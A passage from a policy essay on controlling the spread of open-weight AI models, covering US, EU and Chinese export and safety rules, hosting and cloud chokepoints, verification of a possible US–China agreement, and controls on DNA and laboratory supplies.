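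No general ban seems to have followed by early December. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the US government had not put Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms it names. The government was relying on limits on its own purchases, technical defences against distillation, and support for American open models. The November rule restricted computing power but not the models.

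Mandatory testing hasn't advanced as far. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program before deployment. No such federal requirement seems to be in force.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

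The EU AI Act's exemption for open models ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't forbid the developer to publish the weights, but it holds the developer responsible for risks it can no longer control after publication. This might discourage a cautious company from publishing.

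Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, while GPT-5, which has similar general ability, is well above it. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, so a powerful model trained with less compute isn't automatically exempt. The rules are harder to enforce against a foreign developer with no European business to lose, since Europeans can still download its weights from abroad.

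### China's draft controls

China promotes open models but is preparing to control their export. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On 16 October his government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. The draft would also ban exports of some technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure.

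China's commerce ministry said that without the proposed export controls, non-state actors could use AI technology to threaten "the shared security of humanity", Global Times reports in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This is close to the worry behind Type-1 vulnerabilities. But the controls would also protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, and may do more for that than for safety.

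The draft exempts technology that is already public. It offers open-source projects automatic licences, which let an export go ahead once the company has registered it. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether this will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open models. Even if every company gets its licence at first, the government would have a procedure it could tighten later. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop exports of open models, but is not doing so now.

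No Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and only four since mid-2024 had exceeded 2 trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The size limit would have missed GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters and which CAISI called the most cyber-capable open model in September, though the ranking test or a separate entry on finding software flaws might have caught it. Developers can also design models to stay below the limit. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 with 750 billion parameters and said it matched models three or four times as large.

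Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated it as a proposal on 3 December. One part is already in force, and since 16 October it has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) says this includes licensing a model's weights for use abroad. It's less clear whether it also includes posting weights for anyone to download. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

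### Hosts, cloud providers and export controls after release

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can require licences for chips, for access to models on a company's servers, and for unpublished weights, but it can't recover copies already downloaded abroad. Just Security adds that export controls on open models would end open access by requiring developers to check every user's identity, and would do little about misuse at home.

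Governments can restrict a hosted model much faster. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June required a licence to give any foreigner access to Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 worldwide. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The order had this effect only because Anthropic still held the weights. The order may also have been unlawful. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answer to a user as an export of the model's technology.

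After a model is published, the sites that host its weights are an obvious place to intervene. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse, and an American proposal that Lawfare describes would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A takedown would not remove the copies people already have. Users were at one point downloading gpt-oss-120b three million times a month, or about 4,000 times an hour. If 1,000 people keep a model and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of sharing it again, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Removing a model from the main sites would also make it harder for honest users to find.

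Cloud providers could check their customers' identities and refuse to run certain models. These measures would matter most for very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each, so holding the model in memory requires at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A lone attacker would probably have to rent them. GLM-5.3 would need only two or three, which a small group could buy.

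A provider that rents out whole machines may not know what its customers run on them, and finding out would mean inspecting the work of honest companies too. Attackers could also use stolen accounts or rent from a provider in a country without such rules. The new American rule makes overseas data centers check who owns their customers, but it applies to large amounts of computing power and would not cover someone who rents eight processors for a day.

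### Why one country can't do it alone

While Fable 5 was unavailable, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in mid-June. Z.ai is a Chinese company, so an American ban on publishing dangerous weights would not bind it. Banning the use of Chinese models in America would not erase existing copies there or elsewhere. The burden would fall mainly on law-abiding companies. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey of founders in which nearly half used open-weight models in their products.

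Banning models by country of origin also raises awkward legal questions. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a modified version that a European company hosts. The National Law Review reports that about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, so such cases would be common.

If only American developers stopped publishing weights, users could switch to Chinese models. Just Security expects that governments, universities and startups would do so, because many of them can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed models. The world would then have about as many dangerous weights as before, and American officials would have less influence over how developers tested them. A domestic restriction could still delay the spread of a capability if only American companies had it.

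China's draft controls are some evidence that it will regulate AI. American officials sometimes assume that it won't, and that any American restriction would therefore give away an advantage. Lawfare has called this assumption a fallacy.

### What an agreement would have to verify

If the United States and China agreed that no developer may publish a model that fails certain tests, each would have to check that the other's developers had declared all their large training runs, that every capable model had been tested, and that the weights of those that failed remained secret and secure. They would also need a way to stop developers from moving to a country outside the agreement.

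Publication of a model's weights is easy to detect, but by then it is too late to prevent the damage, so inspectors would have to catch violations earlier. Large training runs need big data centers, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and examine records of how the operators had used them. But if the computing needed to reach a given ability keeps falling as quickly as it did between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, smaller data centers that are easier to hide will soon be enough.

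Testing is more delicate because the inspectors need access to the model. Both governments would worry that inspectors might steal the weights or learn how well the model could attack computer networks. Inspectors could run the tests on the developer's own machines, and the developer could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If the developer later published those weights, outsiders could use the fingerprint to check that they were the ones inspectors had tested. These measures would not reveal a second, more dangerous model in another building. Inspectors would also have to test a version of the model with its refusals removed.

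A leak could be hard to tell from a deliberate violation. If dangerous weights appeared on an anonymous site, the developer's government could blame thieves, perhaps correctly. The agreement would therefore need to set minimum security standards and penalize failures to meet them, whoever released the weights.

The two governments don't trust each other much. China's foreign ministry said that the November chip rule violated agreements between them, according to VOA's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*. Bostrom warns that one reluctant country can delay an international agreement for decades, and that the Cold War powers achieved only limited nuclear disarmament even though both understood the danger. An agreement about open weights would require less than disarmament in one respect, since both governments could keep their most capable models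 and would give up only the option of releasing them to everyone else. Both also say they fear what non-state actors might do.

### Controls on laboratory supplies

Checks on the DNA and equipment that a biological attacker must buy are effective whether or not a model's weights are open. As a starting point, Bostrom recommends measures such as better tracking of key materials, stricter checks on customers and more background checks for staff in certain laboratories. These would burden biologists and their suppliers, but governments wouldn't have to watch the whole population or stop hospitals from running their own models.

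Attackers can look for a DNA supplier that doesn't check orders, or split an order among several companies. Governments therefore need rules that cover every supplier, including those in other countries, and the makers of machines that let customers produce DNA themselves. This is also an international problem, but violations are easier to detect than secret training runs, because inspectors can place test orders and see which suppliers fill them.

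No single measure would need to be nearly perfect if several worked independently. Suppose checks on DNA orders, controls on equipment and background checks each stop 80 per cent of attackers. Together they would let through 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. By one estimate, substantially reducing Type-1 risk requires stopping 99 in 100 attackers, so this combination would be enough. In practice, a skilled attacker who gets past one check is more likely to get past the others, so more than 0.8 per cent would get through. These measures would barely hinder a government with its own laboratories.

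Controls on supplies and controls on weights can also support each other. If a developer waits six months to publish a model that is good at biology, governments can use the time to bring the remaining DNA suppliers under the rules. Publication would then add less danger than it would today.

The same approach is less effective in computer security, where an attacker needs no special supplies and defenders have to repair or replace every exposed machine. Bostrom warns that targeted measures protect against only some possible black balls, and perhaps only temporarily.
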